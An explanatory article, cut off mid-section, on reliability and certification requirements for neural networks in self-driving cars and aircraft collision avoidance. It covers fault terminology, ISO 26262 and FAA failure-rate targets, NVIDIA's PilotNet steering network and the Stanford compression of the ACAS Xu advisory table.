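# Reliability requirements for neural networks in self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance

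## What reliability means when a failure can kill

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. In 2016, engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA published a network that steered a car from camera images, and researchers at Stanford published one that could replace a large stored table in a system that tells aircraft how to avoid each other. A wrong output from either can kill people. Car and aircraft makers have long had rules for how often a deadly fault may occur, but they wrote those rules for brakes, wiring and conventional software.

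Reliability and safety are different properties. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines reliability as the continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. A car that won't start on cold mornings is unreliable but safe. Once a vehicle is moving, safety depends more closely on reliability, because switching off often isn't a safe option. An aircraft in flight can't pull over as a car sometimes can.

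### Fault, error and failure

Engineers use "fault", "error" and "failure" for three stages in how a system goes wrong, although everyday speech treats the words as synonyms. A fault is a defect or disturbance in some part of the system. An error is the wrong value that the fault produces inside the system. A failure is wrong behaviour visible from outside the system.

A car's steering computer might store the number 0.5 as 32 binary digits. If a particle of radiation hits the memory and turns one 0 into a 1, the flipped bit is a fault. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it causes an error. This one is dormant until the processor reads the number to handle the next camera image. The effect then depends on which digit flipped. In the usual 32-bit format, changing the least significant digit moves 0.5 by about 0.00000006, while changing the top digit of the exponent turns it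 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Every calculation that uses the changed number gives a wrong result, which is an error.

A wrong value may not change how the car drives. A later step may multiply it by zero or cap it, or the steering angle may change too little for the tyres to respond. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of the system. A failure occurs if the steering command swings and the car leaves its lane. Fault tolerance means stopping the sequence before a failure occurs, even though some of the system's parts are faulty.

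The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses nearly the same vocabulary in ISO 26262, its standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) reproduces the standard's definitions, in which an error is a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one. Aviation documents use the terms differently. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses "error" for a human mistake, whether by a designer, mechanic or pilot, and "failure" for any part that stops working as intended.

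### Three sources of danger

Random hardware faults occur when chips age, solder cracks or radiation flips bits. Nobody can predict when one will occur in a given car, but failures across large numbers of parts are regular enough for engineers to state a rate. *SISSA* (2024), a paper on monitoring the hardware of cars in use, describes how this rate follows a bathtub curve, which starts high, falls to a long flat stretch, then rises as parts wear out. A single hourly figure describes the flat stretch best. Some faults are permanent, some come and go, and some are transient. A flipped bit is transient because it disappears when the computer reloads the number.

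Systematic faults come from human mistakes, such as a programmer getting a sign wrong or a contractor mislabeling a batch of training images. The mistake is in every copy of the product, and the same conditions will trigger it every time. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) points out that software doesn't wear out and that all of its faults are systematic. Adding up the random failure rates of components therefore can't give its reliability. A second computer protects against a dead chip, but if it runs the same program, it will make the same mistake at the same moment.

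The remaining danger is that the system misjudges a situation even though no part is broken and the software runs exactly as its makers intended. Low sun may wash out a lane marking, for example, or a wet road may reflect it so that the line seems to lie in two places. ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which can lie in the specification or in the performance of the finished system. A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers it. A car maker needs both this standard and ISO 26262, because the hardware part of ISO 26262 excludes nominal performance, meaning how well the system does its job when nothing is broken, and the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 excluded faults that ISO 26262 covers.

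A conventional radar can mistake a bridge for a stopped lorry, but neural networks make misjudgement a larger problem because of the kind of task they are used for. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, describes the usual training method as a search for an approximation to a function that is too complex to program directly. The developers have examples of right answers but no complete description of the right answer for every possible image. If they had one, they might not need the network. On an input unlike any of the examples, the network extrapolates, and no alarm warns that its output may be wrong, because the memory and processor checks still pass.

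With a neural network, it can be hard to tell a systematic fault from an insufficiency. If the training data held too few night scenes, the people who collected it may have made a mistake, or they may have reached the limit of what anyone could have foreseen. Either way, every copy of the network misjudges the same scene, so a spare computer running the same network doesn't protect against the failure.

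### What the target numbers cover

The best-known number in this field is one in a billion, which comes from the FAA's guidance on the systems of large transport aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would cause two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane, must be "extremely improbable". The FAA puts this at an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

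The figure applies to one failure condition at a time, such as the loss of all pitch control. British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of those, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then assumed that systems could cause a catastrophe in no more than a hundred ways and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. Although the figure rests on round guesses, the FAA has kept it because the aeroplanes that manufacturers built using it have had an acceptable record. The agency adds that the values are not accident-rate goals.

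Besides meeting the 10⁻⁹ requirement, a design must not allow any single failure, however unlikely, to lead to a catastrophe. Designers usually reach 10⁻⁹ by ensuring that a catastrophe requires at least two failures together. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden failure has a one in a thousand chance of being present and a second failure occurs about once in a million hours, so multiplying the two gives one in a billion. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and the FAA counts a group of failures as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. That would be very hard to show for two computers running identical copies of a network, because the same bad input would make both fail.

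The FAA did not write this guidance for drones, so for a collision-avoidance system on an unmanned aircraft, the billion-hour figure is more a reference point than a binding limit. An hourly failure rate suits steering, which is in use the whole time a car is moving, but it is an awkward measure for a system that has to act only in rare encounters. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) explains that some industrial standards rate seldom-used functions by failures per use instead.

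For cars, ISO 26262 sorts hazards into four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A, the lowest risk, to D, the highest. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) places a vehicle's guidance system at level D, with a limit of 10⁻⁸ residual hardware failures per hour. This equals 10 FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. The limit for levels B and C is 100 FIT, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). Each limit applies to the combined failure rate of all the hardware behind a safety goal, such as "the car must not steer without a command". If the main computer accounts for 3 of the 10 FIT allowed at level D, 7 remain for the sensors, the wiring and the steering motor.

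This limit covers only random hardware failures. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, describes the quantity as a calculated estimate of how often such failures will cause the hazard. Engineers derive it from the failure rates of components before the car has driven far, though the standard also offers other methods. A steering computer could easily meet the limit and still run a network that steers towards the kerb in fog.

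The two numbers don't show that aviation is ten times stricter, because they measure different things. The car figure covers random hardware failures that violate one safety goal, while the aviation figure covers one failure condition of an aeroplane. The FAA also limits the aviation figure to "statistically controllable" contributors, meaning those that can meaningfully be given a rate. Neither figure includes cases where a network runs without faults but gives the wrong answer.

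### Why software gets a level of rigour

Aviation's approach to software follows from the FAA's position that its probability methods do not directly apply to software. The agency explained in *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the predecessor of the current guidance, that it is "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that remain after testing. In a 2015 mailing-list thread titled *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, Mike Ellims recalled the heads of an FAA certification panel saying that they did not believe anyone could reliably calculate a failure rate for software, and that they applied the 10⁻⁹ figure only to hardware. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with the published text.

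A program with a bug fails as often as daily use presents the inputs that trigger the bug. In principle, somebody could measure this rate, but it depends on both the program and its surroundings, so a new route or denser traffic changes it even when the program stays the same. Directly measuring a rate of one failure in a billion hours would also take an impractical amount of running time.

So regulators look at how people built the software. The FAA calls this development assurance, which means planned, systematic work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. An industry document called DO-178C sets out the accepted method for airborne software. It defines five levels, and the safety assessment of the whole system determines which one applies. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for this work, counts 71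 objectives a developer must meet at level A, 69 at level B and 62 at level C. Some objectives require a check by someone other than the developer.

| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
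| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The last two columns pair failure rates with software levels because both are set by severity. Nobody has shown that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Readers can easily mistake tables that print the rates next to the levels, including those of Rapita Systems and *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, for evidence that it does. Van Eikema Hommes (2016) writes in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a study for the US road safety regulator, that DO-178C uses severity alone as the measure of risk for software.

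Car makers split the problem similarly. ISO 26262 sets a numerical limit for hardware, but for software it lists methods and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each ASIL. For example, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) reports that the only highly recommended error-handling mechanism for a level C item is graceful degradation, in which the system gives up some functions to keep the vital ones. A level D item also needs independent parallel redundancy.

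Rigorous development is only indirect evidence of reliability. Careful work presumably leaves fewer bugs, but no formula converts 71 objectives into a failure rate. The method also assumes that people can write down what the software should do and then check the program against that description. This assumption is a problem for neural networks because of how they work internally.

### What a neural network is

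A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units called neurons, each of which takes in several numbers and outputs one. A neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

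Say a neuron has inputs 0.8 and 0.5, weights 2 and −3, and a bias of 0.1. The sum is 1.6 − 1.5 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is positive, so the neuron outputs 0.2. If the second input rises to 0.6, the sum falls to −0.1 and the neuron outputs zero.

Neurons stand in layers. The first layer receives the raw input, which might be the brightness of each pixel in a camera image or the distance and heading of another aircraft. Each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the answer. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, write the step from one layer to the next in a form equivalent to

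yₖ = φ(Wₖ yₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

where yₖ₋₁ is the list of outputs from the previous layer, Wₖ the table of weights, bₖ the list of biases and φ the activation function. In their definition the last layer leaves out φ, so the final answer can be negative. The kink in the ReLU is what makes depth worthwhile. Without an activation function, any number of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum.

Developers set the weights by training the network on examples, each pairing an input with the desired output. They choose a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the desired ones, and a training program nudges the weights in the direction that reduces it. The simplest network has one weight, w, and outputs w × x. If x is 2, the desired output is 3 and w starts at 1, the network outputs 2. With the squared difference as the loss, the loss is 1. Its slope with respect to w is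 −4, so the loss falls as w rises. A small step to w = 1.2 changes the output to 2.4 and reduces the loss to 0.36. Real training adjusts thousands or millions of weights at once, over a huge number of examples, until the loss stops falling much.

Training normally reduces the average loss over all the examples. A situation that appears once in a hundred thousand images hardly affects that average, even if the network handles it badly. But rare situations are the ones that matter when the target is one failure in many millions of hours.

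When developers train a network before delivery, they then fix its weights. From then on the network is deterministic, as Zhang and Li (2019) note in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*. On sound hardware, the same input always gives the same output. But a network that keeps learning in service needs checks while it runs.

### Why nobody can trace a weight to a requirement

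Conventional aviation software starts from written requirements. One might be that the system issues no warning while the other aircraft is beyond a certain distance. Programmers write code to meet each requirement, and reviewers can trace each requirement to its code and each line of code back to a requirement. A line that traces to no requirement is suspect because it might do something nobody asked for.

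Suppose one of a network's weights is −0.037. No requirement specifies that value. Training arrived at it because, together with all the other weights, it reduced the loss. The weight affects many outputs, and nobody can say what it is for. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, name this as one of the main obstacles to certification. The intended behaviour emerges from the data, and people cannot interpret the numbers that encode it. A reviewer could trace every line of the program that runs the network, since it consists largely of loops that multiply and add, but the program would pass that review even if the weights were terrible. Cima and colleagues write that data and code together now drive the function, where code alone used to.

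Structural coverage, a standard check on test quality, also fails for neural networks. Developers of critical software use it to measure how much of a program's structure their tests have exercised. If no test reaches a branch, either a test is missing or the code shouldn't be there. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input passes through all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can produce 100% coverage. Full coverage therefore gives almost no information about the quality of the tests. They also report that EASA will at first accept no machine-learned components at the two strictest assurance levels.

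Engineers can write requirements for a network as a whole, but how much those requirements can cover depends on the network's inputs. A collision-avoidance network takes in a few physical quantities, so an engineer can require that it output "no turn" whenever the other aircraft is beyond a set distance and moving away. A driving network that takes in camera images is harder to specify, because nobody can define a lane in terms of pixel values.

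Engineers and researchers have proposed four criteria for deciding whether such a network is reliable enough. The first requires the network to keep giving acceptable outputs when some of its neurons, weights or memory cells fail. The second requires mathematical proof that its outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated range. The third allows the network to be imperfect as long as a simpler fallback, which engineers can check fully, takes over where the network is wrong. The fourth relies on test results and the vehicle's record in operation.

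## A neural network that steers a car from camera images

NVIDIA's steering network takes an image from one forward-facing camera and outputs one number, which sets how sharply the car turns. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) called the system DAVE-2 in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, and NVIDIA later renamed it PilotNet. It is an example of end-to-end driving, in which one trained network maps sensor data to driving commands without separately designed stages.

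### ALVINN and DAVE

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University had a much smaller network steering a van by 1989. His paper *ALVINN* describes a network with 1,217 inputs, mostly pixels from a coarse camera image, and a single middle layer of 29 neurons. It had 45 steering outputs, each for a different turn, and the van followed whichever had the highest value. He trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads because gathering enough real ones would have been difficult. The van drove 400 metres along a wooded campus path, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second. The university's hand-written software drove the same course about as accurately at twice that speed, on a faster computer, but its programmers had spent many months on it, while ALVINN's training took half an hour.

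Pomerleau saw that a network needs more than examples of good driving. If every training image comes from the middle of the road, the network has no examples of how to get back there after a mistake. NVIDIA's engineers faced the same problem about 25 years later.

DAVE-2 takes its name from DAVE, a half-metre model truck that the company Net-Scale Technologies built for the US defence research agency DARPA. The company's *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004) describes the truck's network, which used two cameras and had 71,886 adjustable parameters. On test images, the network chose the same option as the human driver (left, right or straight on) 64% of the time. This understates its performance, because the truck could often pass an obstacle on either side. But Bojarski and colleagues reported that the truck averaged only about 20 metres between collisions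 in complex surroundings.

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a later history of the project, reports that DAVE also tended to drive towards the sun when it was low. It did so because the network misjudged the scene, not because a part had broken.

### How NVIDIA trained the network

The engineers fixed three cameras behind a car's windscreen and recorded video and the steering angle while people drove. They expressed each steering command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02 to the right and −0.02 to the left. On a straight road the radius is infinite, which a network can't output, but 1/r is zero.

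By 28 March 2016 the researchers had collected about 72 hours of driving, mostly from central New Jersey, by day and night and in rain, fog and snow. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in lane and sampled ten images a second. They also increased the share of images showing bends so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight.

Human drivers rarely stray far from the lane centre, so ordinary recordings contain few examples of a car returning to it. If the network steers slightly too far left, the next image comes from a position that the training data barely covers. Its next steering command is then likely to be worse, and the car slowly leaves the road. To prevent this, the engineers added images that looked as though the car had drifted sideways or was pointing the wrong way. The left and right cameras supplied two of the sideways views, and software made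 the rest by warping real images. Each added image came with a steering command that would bring the car back into position within two seconds.

In early trials on a small wheeled robot, the team trained the network with shifted images only, and the robot drifted off a path after a few tens of metres. Bojarski and colleagues recalled in 2020 that it stayed on the path once the team added rotated images. However, the warping treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted poles, trees and other cars. In 2016 the engineers thought this did little harm, but it caused trouble later.

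The network has nine layers: a fixed layer that rescales the pixel values, five convolutional layers, and three fully connected layers that turn the result into a steering value. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and applies the same weights at every position, so an edge produces the same response wherever it appears. Because of this reuse, the network has about 27 million connections but only about 250,000 parameters. Training adjusted those parameters to reduce the average squared difference between the network's steering command and the desired one.

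In the car, the system processed 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour. It controlled only the steering, while the car's adaptive cruise control managed the speed. At 108 km/h a car travels one metre between images, so one bad output does little harm if the next is right. Bad outputs are dangerous when they persist, which they tend to do because consecutive images are nearly identical. If low sun causes a bad output for one image, it will probably cause bad outputs for the next thirty.

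### What the tests measured

Before each road test, the engineers tried the network in a simulator that used about three hours, or 100 miles, of recorded driving. The simulator gave the network an image, used the network's steering command to work out where the car would have gone, and warped the next image to match that position. A steering mistake therefore changed the network's next input, as it would on a real road. If the simulated car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back.

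The team converted the count into a percentage called autonomy. They assumed that a real driver would need six seconds to take over, re-centre the car and restart the self-steering:

autonomy = (1 − (number of interventions × 6) / elapsed time in seconds) × 100%

Ten interventions in 600 seconds use up 60 seconds, so autonomy is 90%.

In road tests, the engineers measured how much of the time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive from their office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands. It also covered 10 miles of the Garden State Parkway, a motorway, without an intervention.

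Under the convention that each intervention counts as six seconds, 98% autonomy means 12 interventions an hour, or one every five minutes, because 2% of an hour is 72 seconds. Bojarski and colleagues did not report the number of interventions during the drive. If each one actually lasted 30 seconds, there would have been only 2.4 an hour.

The 10 motorway miles are weak evidence too. The 2020 history reports that early PilotNet averaged about 10 km between takeovers on the same motorway. If takeovers came at random at that rate, about one in five 10-mile (16 km) drives would need none.

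At its strictest level, ISO 26262 allows 10⁻⁸ residual hardware failures an hour, and 12 interventions an hour is more than a billion times that rate. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the ISO limit covers only random hardware failures, and most of the interventions presumably happened because the network misjudged the road while its hardware was working correctly.

An intervention also doesn't always mean a dangerous failure. A car 1.8 metres wide that sits one metre off-centre in a 3.6-metre lane has its wheels 10 centimetres over the line. On an empty road that may be harmless, but beside a lorry it could cause a collision. Drivers also take over out of caution when the car might have recovered by itself. The count can also be too low, if a driver doesn't notice a problem in time.

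NVIDIA always had a safety driver ready to take control, so harm required both the network and the driver to fail. If all 12 interventions an hour averted a collision, the driver could miss only about one in a billion before the combined rate exceeded 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour. If only one intervention in a thousand averted a collision, the driver could miss about one in a million of those that did. Nobody is that attentive, but an alert driver can still make a short road test reasonably safe, and a driverless car has no such backup.

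By 2020 PilotNet averaged about 500 km of motorway between driver takeovers, excluding places where motorways split or merge. That is fifty times further than the early versions, and equals one takeover every five hours at 100 km/h. The improvement may make supervision harder, since a driver who rarely has to act has less reason to stay alert.

The simulator was less reliable than the team had assumed. In 2019 simulated results kept improving while driving on real roads got worse. The networks had learned to steer by the distortions in the warped images, which revealed the path of the human driver who had made the recording. Similar warping had produced both the training images and the test images, so networks with this fault scored well in simulation. To confirm the fault, the engineers recorded the same motorway twice, once near the lane's left edge and once near its right. A sound network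 would have found the centre both times, but the affected ones drifted to whichever side the human had favoured, often copying more than 50% of the human's offset. The figure fell below 5% when the team trained the networks on hand-marked lane centres instead of the human's path.

### What end-to-end learning removes

A conventional self-driving system splits the task into stages. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues, 2019) lists four: perceiving the surroundings and locating the car in them, planning a route, choosing the immediate path, and controlling the motion. Engineers can inspect the result that each stage passes to the next. If the car drifts left, they can check whether the perception stage put the lane line in the wrong place or the controller steered badly. They can also write a requirement for each stage, for example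 that perception must locate lane lines to within 10 centimetres from 30 metres away.

DAVE-2 produces no such intermediate results. Its designers meant the last three layers to act as a controller, but they noted that end-to-end training leaves no clear boundary between the layers that detect the road and those that steer. DAVE-2 also has no written specification of correct steering, only recordings of how particular people steered on particular roads. An engineer can still limit the output, for example by capping how fast the steering wheel turns, but can't use the cap to check whether a gentle left turn is correct for the road ahead.

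The designers accepted this because they expected better driving. In 2016 they argued that engineers choose intermediate goals such as lane detection because people find them easy to interpret, which doesn't guarantee the best performance. In 2020 they added that hand-designed interfaces between stages can lose crucial information. They gave the example of a road near their office where hand-written rules could cope with a bridge but would probably fail 50 metres further on, where repairs had left a patchwork surface. They believed that high performance inevitably meant losing detailed explanations.

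Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues later developed a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence the steering (*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, 2017). It picked out lane markings, parked cars and the grass at the edge of a road. As a check, they moved the highlighted parts sideways in 200 images. The steering changed nearly as much as when they moved the whole image, and much less when they moved only the background. This is good evidence that the network relies on sensible features, but it doesn't show that the network responds correctly to them on every road.

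The designers wrote in 2016 that the network's robustness and the methods for verifying it needed more work. A demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017 showed why. The team had tuned the network on the demonstration course during a rainy spell, and when the sun came out, the car drove worse. After the fencing and banners around the course changed, the car failed to stay in its lane. The engineers fixed both problems by retraining the network on the spot, but only because they were there to notice them.

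Bojarski and colleagues warned in 2020 that bugs in neural networks tend to go unnoticed. A network will usually still give a usable output after a fair number of its weights are set to zero. This tolerance should help against hardware faults, and other researchers have since tested this by flipping bits in driving networks. But it also means that a network trained on mislabelled data can appear to work while driving slightly worse than it should.

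By then NVIDIA had changed PilotNet to produce a path for the car to follow instead of a steering angle, and a separate controller did the steering. The path again gave engineers something to inspect. A steering angle gives little idea of where the car will be a few seconds later, and the car's course also depends on the slope and surface of the road. Other software can compare a path with a map or a detected obstacle.

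### End-to-end driving in 2025 and 2026

The car industry grades automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, a driver must watch the road at all times, while a level 4 car needs no driver within its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for.

Tesla has gone furthest towards a single network. Version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network that turns camera images into control commands for the car (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*). The network took over motorway driving only at the end of that September (Fortune, 2025). Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, explained in a talk that separate modules had been easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult" (quoted in Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are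 more similar than people think*).

In customers' cars, Tesla's software is a level 2 system, and the driver remains responsible. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, which use the same kind of network, started in June 2025 with a safety driver in the passenger seat. By early 2026 Elluswamy was saying that they ran without one, according to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a page about one of his talks.

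Developers no longer rely on imitation alone. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for outcomes such as wider safety margins. Much of this training can take place in simulations of emergencies too rare or dangerous to record. The second stage addresses the weakness of training on average error, although the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

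*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes newer NVIDIA driving models with between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the largest about 28,000 times the size of DAVE-2. The model takes 99 milliseconds to turn images from several cameras into a path for the next six seconds and a written explanation of its decision. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often than a version that output only a path. The explanation doesn't automatically match the driving, so NVIDIA trained the model to make the two agree and reported a 37% improvement in their consistency.

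The paper also acknowledges that end-to-end driving remains brittle in rare, dangerous situations, where a warning from the network would be most useful. As *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) notes, the released version of the model's successor, Alpamayo 1.5, attaches no confidence or other score to its paths, so a separate safety system would have to judge each path by other means.

In production cars, NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end network with conventional safety software. Its level 2 system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses the network for the main driving and runs the safety software in parallel, according to NVIDIA. A planned level 4 version of the Mercedes S-Class has the same two-part design, eeNews Europe reports. Zurvas (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* that the companies extended their partnership in October 2026, with level 4 limousines among its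 goals.

Waymo, whose robotaxis carry passengers with no driver, rejects pure end-to-end driving. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says Waymo still trains its model end to end, but keeps explicit outputs, such as objects and road layout, that other software can check. The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses it to train a smaller one. A separate validation layer checks the paths that the smaller model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer applies physical limits and traffic laws but is itself "AI-based". It may therefore be harder to verify than conventional code.

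Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in August 2026 that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. The interview appeared in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), which names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies using the end-to-end approach. The article also notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with years of testing. Neither the interview nor Waymo's accompanying post gives test results comparing Waymo's design with a pure end-to-end one.

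## A neural network that replaces an aircraft's collision-avoidance table

The Stanford network reproduces a table of numbers that a computer worked out in advance, which is a narrower job than imitating human drivers, as NVIDIA's network does. The table gives a right answer for each of about 120 million situations, so engineers can check the network against every one.

### From written rules to a table of scores

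Collision avoidance is aviation's last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control. The equipment mostly acts in the final minute before a possible collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives the current rate for passenger and cargo jets as roughly one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours.

Airliners now carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which projects the paths of both aircraft forward in straight lines and applies a long list of if-then rules. Simulations suggest it cuts the risk of collision about eightfold when one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold when both have it and follow its advice. But TCAS gives many needless alerts in busy airspace, and changing one rule can have effects that are hard to predict. At the start of the 2010s, the FAA began supporting a replacement, the Airborne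 Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X).

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table that gives each possible advisory a score in each situation. The system issues the advisory with the highest score. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, tells pilots to climb, descend or level off. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns, because many of these aircraft can't climb or descend as well as airliners.

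The Stanford network replaces the table for turns, which has five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. Weak left and weak right are turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right are turns of 3. An aircraft that holds a strong turn for 20 seconds changes its heading by 60 degrees.

Seven quantities, called state variables, describe an encounter:

| Symbol | Meaning |
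|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to own heading |
| v_own | Own speed |
| v_int | Intruder's speed |
| τ | Time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation |
| a_prev | Previous advisory |

The first five describe the encounter as seen from above, and τ sums up the vertical dimension in a single number. The previous advisory lets the system avoid changing its advice needlessly.

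### How dynamic programming fills the table

The developers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions made one after another under uncertainty. The model consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward or penalty for what happens. In ACAS X, the probabilities account for an intruder that speeds up or turns at random and for a pilot who responds late. The penalty is very large for a collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

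A method called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. Suppose a collision scores −1,000 points and a turn advisory scores −1. One second before closest approach, flying straight on carries a 3% risk of collision, so its score is −30. Turning left carries a 1% risk and requires an advisory, so its score is −10 − 1 = −11. The left turn has the better score, so the state is also scored −11.

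The computer can now score the states one second earlier. If flying straight leads to that dangerous state 5% of the time and to safety otherwise, waiting scores 5% of −11, or −0.55. Turning at once loses at least 1 point, so waiting is better. If the chance were 20%, waiting would score −2.2, and an immediate turn that removed the danger would be better. The computer repeats this step, moving back one second at a time, until every state has a score for every advisory.

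Because sensors are imperfect, the system considers several possible states and averages each advisory's scores across them, weighted by each state's probability. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a state in which "clear of conflict" scores −1 and a left turn scores −2, and a 30% chance of a state in which "clear of conflict" scores −20 and a left turn scores −3. The averages are −6.7 for "clear of conflict" and −2.3 for the left turn, so the system advises the turn, even though "clear of conflict" scores better in the more likely state. A compressed version of the table must therefore preserve the scores as well as the best advisory.

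### Why the table did not fit

The full calculation produces hundreds of gigabytes of numbers. The developers shrank the data 180-fold by dropping grid points in regions where the scores change smoothly. The remaining 120 million states, with five scores each, make 600 million numbers, which take up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

Ordinary computers can easily hold that much, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) wanted a version of the table that would run on older certified equipment. They found no formal size limit for such equipment but judged that anything under 120 megabytes would fit. Avionics memory has grown since then. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest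 versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes, about a fifth of the table's size.

Simpler compression methods left the table too large or changed too many of its advisories. Storing each number in two bytes instead of four had worked well for an early ACAS Xa table, but it would still leave this one at 1.2 gigabytes. The first paper on the network, *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016) by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, also tested a method called origami, which folds together similar or mirror-image parts of the table. The smallest origami version took 173 megabytes and changed the best advisory in 11.6% of states. The 2018 paper tried decision trees, which sort states through a series of threshold questions, but trees of up to 100 megabytes changed more than 6% of advisories.

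### Training a network to copy the table

The network takes in the seven state variables, passes them through six layers of ReLU neurons, and outputs five scores, one per advisory. Its roughly 600,000 parameters take up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size. Training took four days on four graphics processors.

The researchers trained the network on the whole table and tested it on the same table, because they wanted it to memorise the table. In most machine learning, testing on the training data would be a mistake, because a network can memorise its examples and still do badly on new ones.

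The usual loss, the average squared difference, was poorly suited to this task. Suppose the table gives strong left a score of −1.00 and clear of conflict −1.10. One network outputs −1.08 and −1.04, and another outputs −0.90 and −1.30. The squared differences add up to 0.01 for the first network and 0.05 for the second, so the first has the lower loss. But the first network has swapped the order of the two advisories, so the aircraft would fly straight on when it should turn hard left. Close scores like these are common in the table.

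Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which multiplies the penalty when the network scores the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. The multiplier for the best advisory is four times the multiplier for the others, because each state has one best advisory and four others. With multipliers of 40 and 10, for example, the first network's loss rises to about 0.29, while the second network's stays at 0.05 because its errors only widen the gap between the right advisory and the wrong one.

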